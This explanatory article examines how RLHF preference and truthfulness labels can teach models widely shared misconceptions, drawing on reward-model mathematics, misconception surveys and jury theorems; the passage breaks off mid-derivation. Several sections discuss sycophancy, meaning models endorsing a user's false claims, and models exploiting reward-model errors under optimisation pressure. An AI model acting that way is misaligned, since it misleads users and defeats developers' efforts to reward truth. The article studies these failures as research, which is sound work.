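# How preference and truthfulness data can entrench widely shared human misconceptions

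## How human labels become rewards and truth scores

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human judgement. They pay people to mark which of two model answers is better, or whether an answer is true, and then use these marks, or labels, to train further models and to grade finished ones. The best-known form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It lets developers train a model without defining a good answer, because people can usually pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't write it themselves. But the raters' mistakes go into the training data too. Some false beliefs are so common that many potential raters, often a majority, hold them. Raters can then agree on a wrong answer, and a model that learns from their agreement can learn to score the falsehood above the truth.

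The sun looks white from space, but yellowish from the ground because the atmosphere scatters away some of its blue light. Suppose a user writes that the sun is yellow when viewed from space and asks for a comment, and a rater has to choose between two answers. One agrees, fluently and with reasons, while the other says that the sun would look white and explains why. This myth is one of 266 that *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used to test what raters prefer.

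### Collecting and combining the choices

By this point, developers have trained the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing (pretraining), then trained it further on prompts paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of the next stage. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six pairs and nine gave 36.

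Anthropic's early data came from live conversations instead. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A worker wrote a message, saw two possible replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred it, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Discarding most of this information about strength is common. According to Nathan Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture from his course on RLHF, interfaces range from a thumbs-up button to eight-point scales, but almost everyone trains on pairs with one answer chosen and one rejected.

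Some projects have several raters judge the same pair and keep a single consensus label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA did this for more than 40,000 pairs. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale that ran from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better". The team averaged the three closest scores and discarded the pair if those three were far apart. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but it can also remove a correct judgment. Suppose four of five raters think the sun is yellow and put the answer that agrees two points ahead, while the fifth knows it is white and puts the correction two points ahead. The procedure discards the fifth score as an outlier and records a firm preference for the falsehood. Agreement in the filtered dataset was high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but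 kappa measures how closely the remaining scores matched, not whether they were correct.

When only one person judges each pair of answers, as in Anthropic's early conversations, developers pool the judgments later by fitting one set of scores to many people's choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the common assumption that people prefer one answer in any pair with some fixed probability, and that disagreement among raters is noise around that probability.

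### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to put out a number instead of text. (Some papers call it a preference model.) Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, ties these scores to the raters' choices:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

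Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are two answers to it, $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$. The right-hand side, known as the logistic function, depends only on the difference between the two scores, which it converts to a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for $a$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

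Developers fit the model by minimising the average of $-\log P(a \succ b)$ over all pairs, where $a$ is the answer the rater chose. This makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose the answer that the sun is yellow. If all 100 choices are entered separately, the loss is lowest when the yellow answer scores $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85 points, higher than the other. If the developer first combines them into one consensus label, the 30 correct choices are discarded. The loss on that pair then keeps falling as the yellow answer's lead grows, and only the other examples and the limits of training restrain that growth.

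The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. The score estimates which answers raters choose, and the model extends it to prompts that no rater saw, so a preference for one sort of answer can spread well beyond the pairs it was learned from. The reward gap summarises the damage as the average score of answers that endorse a false belief minus the average score of answers that correct it. If the gap is positive, the reward model favours the falsehoods.

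### Training against the score, or selecting by it

In the InstructGPT procedure the language model next writes answers to fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them, with no human labels attached. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the language model towards answers that scored well. Apart from an optional term that mixes in ordinary text prediction, the quantity it tries to make large, on average, is

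$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The second term is a penalty for drifting from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets its size. OpenAI added it because a model that chases the score too hard starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

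Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without further training the language model. The developer samples N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Anthropic used this method, most often with 16 samples, to produce some of the replies its workers compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, but it uses the same Bradley–Terry formula and the same labels. A larger N or a smaller $\beta$ increases optimisation pressure, which pushes answers further towards whatever the reward model scores highly and may therefore reproduce more of any error in it.

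### Truth scores

A developer who wants to know only whether an answer is true can train a truthfulness classifier. Each training example is a single statement or answer labelled true or false, rather than a pair with a preferred answer. The classifier outputs a probability $p$ that the text is true, and training typically minimises $-\log p$ on texts labelled "true" and $-\log(1-p)$ on those labelled "false". Preference projects often also collect such labels. InstructGPT's contractors marked each answer yes or no for "hallucination", and NVIDIA's raters had a checkbox for incorrect information.

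Preference labels and truth labels fail differently. Lambert points out that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one number. An annotator who believes that the sun is yellow may therefore still prefer a correction because it is better explained, while one who knows that the sun is white may prefer an answer that repeats the myth because it is warmer. Asking only whether the sun looks yellow from space removes much of the influence of style and tone, but it also makes a believer less likely to choose the right label by accident. Whether a classifier learns the myth then depends largely on whether its labels come from a vote or from checked reference answers.

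### Three sources of wrong labels

Three raters might all pick the answer that the sun is yellow, but for different reasons. One misread the question, another believes the answer, and the third knows that the sun is white but thinks a friendly assistant should go along with the user. The available datasets typically hold only the prompt, the answers and the choice, so nobody can tell afterwards which reason led to a given label.

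Random labeling errors are relatively harmless because a majority vote removes most of them. If each rater independently gives a wrong label 20% of the time, the majority of five raters is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 0.04%. Adding raters keeps reducing the error rate as long as each rater is right more often than wrong and their errors are independent.

A misconception breaks the second condition, because raters have often learned the same wrong thing from the same schoolbooks and drawings. If 70% of the pool believes the sun is yellow and everyone answers as they believe, a single rater is wrong 70% of the time, a majority vote of five raters about 84%, and a majority vote of 25 about 98%. Adding raters makes the consensus label a better estimate of what the pool believes, which improves accuracy only when those who hold the misconception are a minority. In *RLHF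 May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that pooling recovers the signal in preference data when raters understand the question alike, hold stable views, and answer through an interface that does not distort them. A shared misconception about a fact can meet all three conditions, and pooling then reproduces the error.

The third rater's fault is sycophancy, agreement with the user's stated or implied view even when it is false. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy in models as endorsing a claim the model would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to support it. A rater can reward such an answer regardless of their own beliefs. Using many raters helps if only a few are unusually deferential, because the others outvote them, but not if the instructions or ordinary politeness push most raters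 the same way. Removing the user's opinion from the prompt helps distinguish sycophancy from misconception. A rater who still picks "yellow" when the prompt only asks what colour the sun looks from space is not deferring to the user.

### Instructions and working conditions

Labelling instructions normally stay inside the laboratory and its contractors, Lambert notes. The ones that have come out differ a good deal on facts.

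OpenAI's contractors had to weigh how helpful, truthful and harmless an answer was. For the final evaluations, OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness on most tasks, and told raters that an answer should refute a false premise in the question. For the training labels, however, OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first. The sun example is close to the worst case for that rule, because the false answer may well feel like the helpful one.

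Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful", and its longer instructions asked them to fact-check specific claims and to distrust statistics and web links. Bai and colleagues nevertheless "did not expect" much checking, and found that workers often preferred answers with links that did not work. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) asked less of raters. It defined "helpful" as whatever the rater personally found more useful, and let raters do some light research or skip the task if the topic was unfamiliar. NVIDIA's guidelines were the most demanding of these. Raters could check facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools, and they had a box to tick when an answer should have addressed a false premise, though only if the omission made the answer confusing or misleading. Sharma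 and colleagues forbade all outside checking in their experiment, to see how well non-experts judge without help.

Letting labelers look things up gives limited protection against misconceptions, because people search when they are unsure, and few people feel unsure about the colour of the sun.

Looking things up also takes time. About 80% of Anthropic's early data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that pays by the task, so a careful worker earned less per hour than a quick one. Later accounts from workers suggest that this time pressure has persisted. A rater of Google's AI answers told *The Guardian* in 2025 that her time to read, fact-check and rate around 500 words or more had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15, in a passage the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. In December 2024, Google also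 stopped letting contractors skip prompts outside their expertise and told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest, Techzine reported in *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*.

### The mix of feedback in 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several inputs to training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three openly documented models through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and two of them through a further stage with automatically checked rewards. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The study did not test shared misconceptions, but it is a reason to be careful about blaming raters'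 choices for every falsehood a finished model repeats.

AI judgements have replaced some of the human labels. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness and used AI feedback for harmlessness, and the reward model behind Claude 2 combined the two. In some public datasets, GPT-4 made all the comparisons. An AI judge may avoid a common misconception, or it may have learned it from its training text. The claim that the sun is yellow was among the myths that Claude 2 (2023) rated most likely to be true.

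Developers also write rubrics, lists of criteria that a person or an AI judge uses to grade an answer. AWS's documentation page *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* includes an evaluation rubric that has an AI judge look for self-contradictions and gaps in reasoning. A consistent argument that the sun is yellow could pass that check, and a rubric catches the error only if its writer knew to include the right answer.

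Software can check answers in mathematics, programming and some formatting tasks without human judgement. Human feedback is still used elsewhere. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialist raters, and Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. But questions prone to popular misconceptions, such as the colour of the sun from space, can have a right answer and still be sent to the same judges as poems and travel advice, unless somebody has already given the checking program the answer.

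## Which false beliefs most people share, and how often crowds get facts wrong

How much shared misconceptions harm training data depends on how many questions, like the one about the sun's colour, most people get wrong. Surveys of misconceptions show how large a mistaken majority can be, but not how often the majority is mistaken, because researchers usually fill them with statements they expect people to get wrong. Tests that use a broad mix of questions are a better guide to how often crowds are wrong.

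### Surveys of popular misconceptions

The idea that people learn better when teaching matches their "learning style", such as visual or auditory, is one of the most widely held false beliefs that surveys have measured. People do have preferences, but research has found that children learn no more effectively when teachers follow them. For *Dispelling the Myth* (2017), Macdonald, Germine and colleagues asked 3,877 American visitors to a research website, all of whom had attended at least some college, to mark 32 statements about the brain and learning as true or false. In the largest group, 3,045 people who were neither educators nor heavily trained in neuroscience, 93% marked the learning-styles claim as true. Majorities also believed that seeing letters backwards is a common sign of dyslexia (76%), that being "left-brained" or "right-brained" helps explain differences in learning (64%),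 and that sugary snacks make children less attentive (59%). Just 36% believed that people use only 10% of their brains, perhaps the most famous claim on the list, so a majority vote would have rejected it.

Teachers hold many of the same beliefs. Dekker, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Neuromyths in Education*, surveyed 242 teachers in England and the Netherlands, nearly all of them interested in brain research, and let them answer "do not know". More than half believed seven of the 15 myths on the list, and over 90% in each country believed in learning styles. *The Persistence of Neuromyths in the Educational Settings*, a review of such surveys, includes one of 3,451 Latin American teachers, who on average accepted about half of the myths they were shown. Belief in learning styles was still common in a recent sample of 269 university teachers in Ecuador, surveyed between November 2025 and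 February 2026. Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis and colleagues (2026) report in *Educational neuromyths in higher education* that 90.7% of them agreed with matching teaching to learning styles. No record survives of how the participants were recruited, so the figure describes only them.

Most people also hold false beliefs about memory. *What People Believe about How Memory Works* (Simons and Chabris, 2011) reports an automated telephone poll of 1,838 Americans, weighted to match the population by sex, age, race and region. Respondents were asked whether they agreed with six false statements. Of these respondents, 83% agreed that people with amnesia typically can't recall their own name, 78% that people generally notice unexpected things even while attending to something else, 63% that memory works like a video camera, and 55% that hypnosis helps witnesses recall crimes accurately. The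 other two statements got 48% and 37% agreement. The researchers also gave the six statements to 16 professors who had each studied memory for more than ten years, and at least 13 of them disagreed with each statement.

The public does worse than chance on questions about world development. The Swedish foundation Gapminder, which campaigns against ignorance about global trends, commissioned polls of about 12,000 people in 14 rich countries for its *Misconception Study 2017* (2017). Each of the 12 questions had three options, so random guessing would average four right answers, but people averaged 2.2. About 15% got all 12 wrong, which a guesser would do less than 1% of the time. When asked whether 20%, 40% or 60% of girls in low-income countries complete primary school, only 7% chose the right answer, 60%. When fewer than a third of people pick the right one of three options, at least one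 wrong option must be more popular, so a vote would pick a wrong answer. Gapminder repeated the exercise in seven countries with nine questions about refugees for its *Refugee Misconception Study* (2023), and people averaged 2.1 right. In Gapminder's *Sustainable Development Misconceptions Study 2020* (2020), 5% of respondents in four Nordic countries got all 18 questions wrong.

These numbers depend a good deal on which questions are asked. Gapminder left a thirteenth question, about climate experts' forecasts, out of its 2017 results because 87% of people got it right. People also do much better on surveys of more ordinary science. Pew Research Center (2015) asked 3,278 American adults 12 science questions, and they averaged 7.9 right. In a National Science Foundation survey of more than 2,200 Americans, reported in *One in four Americans unaware that Earth circles Sun* (2014), 74% knew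 that the Earth circles the Sun. But according to Business Insider's *Here's The Basic Science Question That 1 in 4 Americans Got Wrong*, only 47% knew that lasers don't work by focusing sound waves, 48% that humans developed from earlier species, and 39% that the universe began with a huge explosion.

### Repetition, plausibility and misleading cues

Repeating a statement makes people more inclined to think it true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, participants read a set of statements, then later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the likely absence of small studies with weak results, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings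 by 0.37 standard deviations. The size of the effect did not differ significantly between true and false statements.

Seeing a false statement once before makes it seem only slightly more true, and seldom changes anyone's verdict. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, asked 296 Americans to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). One earlier viewing raised the average rating of false trivia from 2.80 to 2.95, and of conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91. But when Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times, perceived truth kept rising with the number of viewings. Someone who has heard a misconception since primary school has encountered it far more often than that, though no laboratory study runs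 long enough to measure the total effect.

Knowing better only partly protects people from the effect of repetition, as the title of one study states: *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. In *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that the effect is usually larger for ambiguous statements. Repetition is therefore most likely to increase belief in claims that sound as if they could be true.

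The effect of repetition also depends on what people are doing when they first read a claim. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 when participants had to judge truth at the first reading, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. A worker who reads the same false claim in dozens of model answers while comparing their tone and usefulness is probably closer to the second situation. When experimenters told participants that a statement was false, repetition on average made it less believable, though bare labels such as "false" did little in the few studies that tested them.

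Repetition explains how a falsehood gains ground better than it explains why so many people start from the same one. Often they rely on the same cue. In experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat, which Jarrett (2012), in *When are two heads better than one?*, describes, most people thought that Bern has more inhabitants than Zurich, because Bern is the Swiss capital. A country's capital is often its largest city, so the cue is a good one in general, and here it misleads nearly everyone in the same direction. A question to which most people give the wrong answer is a consensually wrong item. (Confidence misleads on such items as well, which matters for the schemes that weight raters by it.)

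People can usually name the way they prefer to take in information, and *Why educators endorse a neuromyth* explains that they then wrongly assume it is also the way they learn best. Simons and Chabris suspect that films such as *The Bourne Identity* gave the public its mistaken idea of amnesia. Other beliefs were once nearly right. Gapminder notes that about 20% of girls in low-income countries finished primary school when records began in 1972, and about 40% did in the early 2000s, so people who chose those answers may have been remembering old facts correctly. Hassan and Barber explain that people learn to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth because the two often go together in daily life.

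### Education and expertise

Developers could not avoid most of the problem by hiring graduates, because education reduces some of these false beliefs but leaves them common. Simons and Chabris found that 78% of people without any college believed that memory works like a video camera, compared with 47% of those who had been to graduate school. But the belief that people generally notice unexpected events was about equally common in the two groups, at 84% and 83%. Macdonald and colleagues found that the general public believed an average of 68% of seven "classic" brain myths, compared with 56% for educators and 46% for people who had taken many neuroscience courses. A graduate degree was the strongest predictor of doing well, but it was associated with rejecting less than one additional myth out of the seven.

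The neuroscience group resembles a panel of specialists working just outside their speciality. Only 14% of them thought that people use 10% of their brains, but 78% accepted the learning-styles claim, slightly more than the educators did. As Macdonald and colleagues point out, that claim has more to do with research on learning than with neuroscience. By contrast, Simons and Chabris's memory professors were experts on the exact statements they judged, and they accepted almost none of the misconceptions.

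General knowledge of a subject may not protect people from false beliefs about it. Dekker and colleagues found that teachers who knew more facts about the brain were more likely to believe the myths. In Ecuador, Pesantez Aviles and colleagues found a weak correlation in the same direction (0.25), and 92% average agreement with four statements that the evidence supports. *From neuromyths to neuroscience literacy*, a 2026 survey of 142 staff in Chilean special schools, found no significant link between the two. People interested in the brain read more about it, and much of what they read is wrong, so learning true facts probably isn't what causes the false beliefs.

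Highly educated people did no better on Gapminder's questions. One group of Nobel laureates and medical researchers scored among the worst, according to an extract from *Factfulness* published by Quick and Dirty Tips. Direct correction seems to work better than general education. After years of campaigning in Sweden, Gapminder found that the share of Swedes who answered its vaccination question correctly had risen from 8% to 27%, which is still below the third that guessing would produce. Of those who answered correctly in the follow-up, 46% said they had learned the facts from Gapminder or its co-founder Hans Rosling.

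### A crowd's answers to 1,000 questions

The research described so far looked for subjects that people get wrong. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) tried to choose questions without looking for error. They chose 50 topics, from the populations of countries to dog breeds, common sayings and election news. For each topic, student volunteers found a body of questions online and drew 20 at random. The researchers then collected more than 500,000 answers from 1,707 American workers on Mechanical Turk, who faced a timer and were told not to look anything up. The team took the median as the crowd's answer on the 20 topics with numerical answers, and the most popular choice on the 30 multiple-choice topics.

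On average, the crowd's answer to a question was more accurate than about 65% of individual answers. Over a whole topic of 20 questions, the crowd was more accurate than about 85% of individuals. Even well-informed people sometimes make mistakes, while the crowd rarely does badly across a whole topic. A developer who replaced the crowd with one randomly chosen worker would usually lose accuracy.

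However, the percentile is a poor guide to how often the crowd is wrong. On a multiple-choice question, all the right answers tie and so do all the wrong ones, and the researchers gave tied answers the average position in their group. If 70% of people are wrong and the crowd's choice is wrong too, the crowd ranks at the 35th percentile. If 95% are right and so is the crowd, it ranks only at about the 52nd. A rank below 50 on these questions therefore means that the most popular answer was wrong, and the crowd did rank that low on some of them.

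The crowd chose correctly on 72% of the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would have given 25%, and was wrong on the other 28%, or about 168 of 600. Simoiu and colleagues found large differences between questions even within one topic, and they did not settle what makes a topic hard for a crowd. They noticed that a few people consistently beat the crowd on some topics, such as country populations, but hardly anyone did on others, such as the prices of goods.

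In the version of the experiment that showed people the most popular answers so far, the crowd's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 72% to 67%. When the first three people happened to answer badly, later participants followed them, and the crowd did not recover. A labelling interface that displays earlier ratings could similarly spread a misconception to raters who would not have made the mistake on their own.

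### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

Judging news articles is closer than identifying dog breeds to what raters of chatbot answers do. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues obtained 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for fact-checking because they were spreading widely, concerned health or civic matters, or looked likely to mislead. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. Separately, 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers each read the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles and rated their accuracy on seven scales, which the researchers averaged. Half of the workers also saw the publisher's name.

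The three fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average (1 would be perfect agreement). The average rating from a politically balanced group of 12 workers who didn't see the publisher correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.57. For 22 workers who did see it, the correlation was 0.66. These are impressive results for people who had read only two sentences, although the comparison slightly favors the crowd because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings.

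Allen and colleagues also tested whether the crowd could tell true articles from the rest. Given one article of each kind, a crowd of 26 workers who saw the publisher would rate the true one higher 86% of the time. When the researchers turned the ratings into a verdict for each article, a crowd of that size was right on 82.6% of the articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, so it got about one in six of them wrong. It was right on 74.2% of the articles on which the fact-checkers disagreed, but these made up about half of the total, and it is harder to say who was mistaken about them.

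*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) tested how well ordinary users judge news as it appears. No simple way of combining their verdicts, such as taking the most common one, was especially accurate compared with professional fact-checkers, according to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact-Check Fake News in Real Time?*, a summary from CSMaP, the team's research centre at New York University. Machine learning usually did better than simple counting but still fell short of the professionals. Both approaches worked best when the team used only raters with high political knowledge.

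The two results conflict less than they seem to, and CSMaP's critique, *A Modest Ox* (2021), itself calls Allen's findings encouraging. A crowd's ratings can correlate well with the truth if they put articles in roughly the right order, even when a false article still lands on the "accurate" side of the scale. Taking the most common verdict is a stricter test, because each article's label is either right or wrong. Training labels are usually verdicts like these, so Godel's result is probably the better guide to them, at least for fresh news.

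Social media companies have since put crowd checking into practice. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The system, once named Birdwatch and now Community Notes, generally displays a note only when people who tend to disagree with each other rate it helpful. Saeed et al. (2022), who compared Birdwatch with professional fact-checkers, distinguished how reliable a volunteer's judgement is from how helpful other users find it. This distinction matters because the display rule relies on helpfulness ratings. The rule stops one political camp from outvoting the other, but it does nothing about a false belief that both camps hold. Volunteers also choose which posts to annotate, so a claim that nobody doubts is unlikely to get a note.

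### Crowd workers and the general public

Mechanical Turk workers supplied most of Anthropic's early preference data and much of the evidence above, so it matters whether they know more than other people. They seem to know much more about textbook science. In *Does the Sun revolve around the Earth?*, Cooper and Farid (2016) asked 1,014 American workers with good records on the site seven questions from the National Science Foundation's survey. The workers averaged 90% correct, compared with 65% for the public. One in 25 workers thought that the sun goes around the Earth, compared with one in four Americans. The workers also did well on two questions that fewer than half of the public had answered correctly, with 83% right about lasers and 82% right about the origin of the universe.

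Workers on the site tend to be younger and better educated than the American public, but that explains very little of the gap. When Cooper and Farid reweighted the answers to match the public by sex, age and education, the average fell by one point, to 89%. Part of the gap may come from the setting, since the workers chose to take a short written quiz, while members of the public answered aloud during an interview of about 90 minutes. Looking up the answers is a less likely explanation, because workers finished in just over two minutes on average and were paid the same whatever their score.

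The advantage disappeared on popular psychology. In *Common (Mis)Beliefs about Memory*, Simons and Chabris (2012) gave their six memory statements to 982 Mechanical Turk workers, then weighted this survey and their telephone survey to match the 2010 census. On average, the workers agreed with 50.3% of the false statements and the telephone sample with 50.8%. Schools probably teach that the Earth goes round the sun more reliably than they teach how memory works.

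Two groups with equal averages can still produce different labels. With this weighting, 52.7% of the telephone sample believed that memory works like a video camera, but only 46.9% of the workers did. A large enough panel drawn from the telephone sample would usually approve the claim, while one drawn from the workers would usually reject it. The label depends on who is in the pool when about half the population holds the belief. A panel of workers would still usually mislabel the claim about amnesia, because 81% of them had it wrong.

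These comparisons date from 2011 to about 2014, and developers now also hire specialists through other companies. These specialists may well do better within their own fields, but the results for the neuroscience group in Macdonald and colleagues' survey are a reason not to assume that they will do better in neighboring fields.

### The size of the wrong minority

Crowds can thus be good on average and reliably wrong on some questions. How many questions depends heavily on who chose them and why.

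| Questions | How researchers chose them | Who answered | Majority or most popular answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook science (Cooper and Farid) | Standard science-literacy items | Mechanical Turk workers | 0 of 7 |
| Multiple choice on 30 topics (Simoiu and colleagues) | Random draws from collections found online | Mechanical Turk workers | 28% of 600 |
| Brain and learning, full list (Macdonald and colleagues) | Facts and suspected myths together | Online volunteers | 9 of 32 (28%) |
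| Brain myths (Dekker and colleagues) | Recognised myths | Teachers | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Memory, 2011 survey (Simons and Chabris) | Expected misconceptions | Telephone sample | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Memory, 2012 survey (Simons and Chabris) | The same six statements | Mechanical Turk workers | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| "Classic" brain myths (Macdonald and colleagues) | Seven from the full list of 32 | Online volunteers | 6 of 7 (86%) |

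The two figures of 28% match by coincidence. Macdonald and colleagues deliberately included known myths in their list, and they suspected that people had misread two of the nine statements that most respondents got wrong. Without those two, the figure is 7 of 30, or 23%. For just the seven classic myths in the same survey, it is 86%.

Simoiu and colleagues' 28% is the closest thing to an error rate for questions that weren't chosen because people get them wrong, but most of those errors may not be misconceptions. The most popular wrong answer may have had only a third of the votes, and someone who can't tell one flower from another lacks knowledge rather than holding a false belief. The researchers also tried to leave out questions that everyone could answer, which raises the figure. A majority therefore shared a false belief on at most 28% of the questions in their set, and probably on far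 fewer. The share could be higher in a set with more questions about health, psychology or world affairs.

Crowds seem to get ordinary factual questions wrong between almost never and about a quarter of the time, and shared misconceptions cause an unknown share of those errors. For questions that touch a well-known myth, the error rate is roughly a third to six in seven.

The effect of myths on a whole dataset depends on how often they come up. If they bear on 2% of the factual questions and the majority is wrong on two-thirds of those, about 1.3% of the questions would get a wrong consensus label because of myths. If they bear on 15%, the figure is 10%. The first dataset would look excellent in a spot check of random items, but if its raters were like Macdonald and colleagues' volunteers, nearly every label on the learning-styles claim would be wrong.

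## What theory predicts when most raters share an error

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how often a majority vote reaches the right answer. The situation he analysed is close to a labelling task. Each of $n$ voters picks one of two options, only one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability $p$ of picking it, and one voter's success makes another's neither more nor less likely. If $n$ is odd, so that there are no ties, the majority is right with probability

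$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where $k$ is the number of correct votes. When $p$ is above one half, this probability rises as voters join and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more often someone tosses it, the likelier it is that most tosses come up right.

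When $p$ is below one half, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes the majority less reliable. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right falls towards zero. The online encyclopedia MathWorld notes that the best jury in this case has one member.

Suppose 60% of a pool of raters hold a myth and vote by it, so a single rater is right with probability $p = 0.4$. A majority vote of five raters is right 31.7% of the time (23.0% for exactly three correct votes, 7.7% for four and 1.0% for five), and a majority vote of 101 raters is right only about 2% of the time.

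With more than two options, a myth can win without a majority. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, studied developers who sample $N$ answers from a language model and keep the most common one. If the right answer has probability $p_1$ and some wrong answer has a higher probability $p_k$, they proved that the vote picks the right answer with probability at most

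$$e^{-N(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1})^2}$$

The same bound applies to people drawn at random. On Gapminder's question about girls' schooling, which 7% answered correctly, the more popular of the two wrong options must have received at least 46.5% of the answers. A vote among 25 such people would pick the right answer at most 1.3% of the time. Replacing the people with repeated samples from one AI judge wouldn't help on any question where that judge usually repeats the misconception.

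### Better averages, worse myths

Condorcet's assumptions, that raters vote independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, are hard to satisfy together. Because raters share misconceptions, their votes across a whole dataset are not independent. Their votes on a single question are independent if the raters are drawn at random from a pool and don't confer. But the second assumption must then hold for that question, and it fails when most of the pool believes a myth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

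Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for misleading questions. Voters need only a tendency to competence, meaning that questions that 60% of people get right are at least as common as questions that 40% get right, and the same holds for every other pair of percentages that adds up to 100%. Larger groups still do better on average, but they never become infallible. Their accuracy approaches the share of questions that most people get right, plus half the share on which people are evenly split.

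In a hypothetical dataset, 90% of the questions are ordinary ones that 80% of raters get right, and 10% are myths that 20% get right. With one rater per question, 74% of the labels are correct. A majority vote of five raters raises this to 85%, and a vote of 25 raises it to just under the 90% ceiling. On the myths alone, accuracy falls from 20% to 6% and then to about 0.04%. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would conclude that the extra raters were worth the money, which is true for the ordinary questions but not for the myths.

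In principle, a weighted voting rule could do better, since the optimal rule gives negative weight to a voter who is usually wrong. But using it here would require knowing in advance which questions mislead people.

### From votes to a trained model

Now let raters from the 60% pool judge many pairs of answers, each pair setting the myth against its correction. If the developer records single votes, the myth wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces that rate when the myth's score is higher by

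$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41$$

which is the reward gap. If instead a fresh panel of five votes on each pair and the developer keeps only the consensus label, the myth wins 68.3% of the labels and the gap grows to $\ln(0.683/0.317) = 0.77$. Panels of 101 would push it to about 3.9. Voting first therefore enlarges the error. It also enlarges the lead of the truth on questions that most raters get right, so this is no argument against voting in general.

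The next step is to train a language model against these scores. The InstructGPT procedure rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model. If training found the exact optimum of that trade-off, the new probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ would be

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

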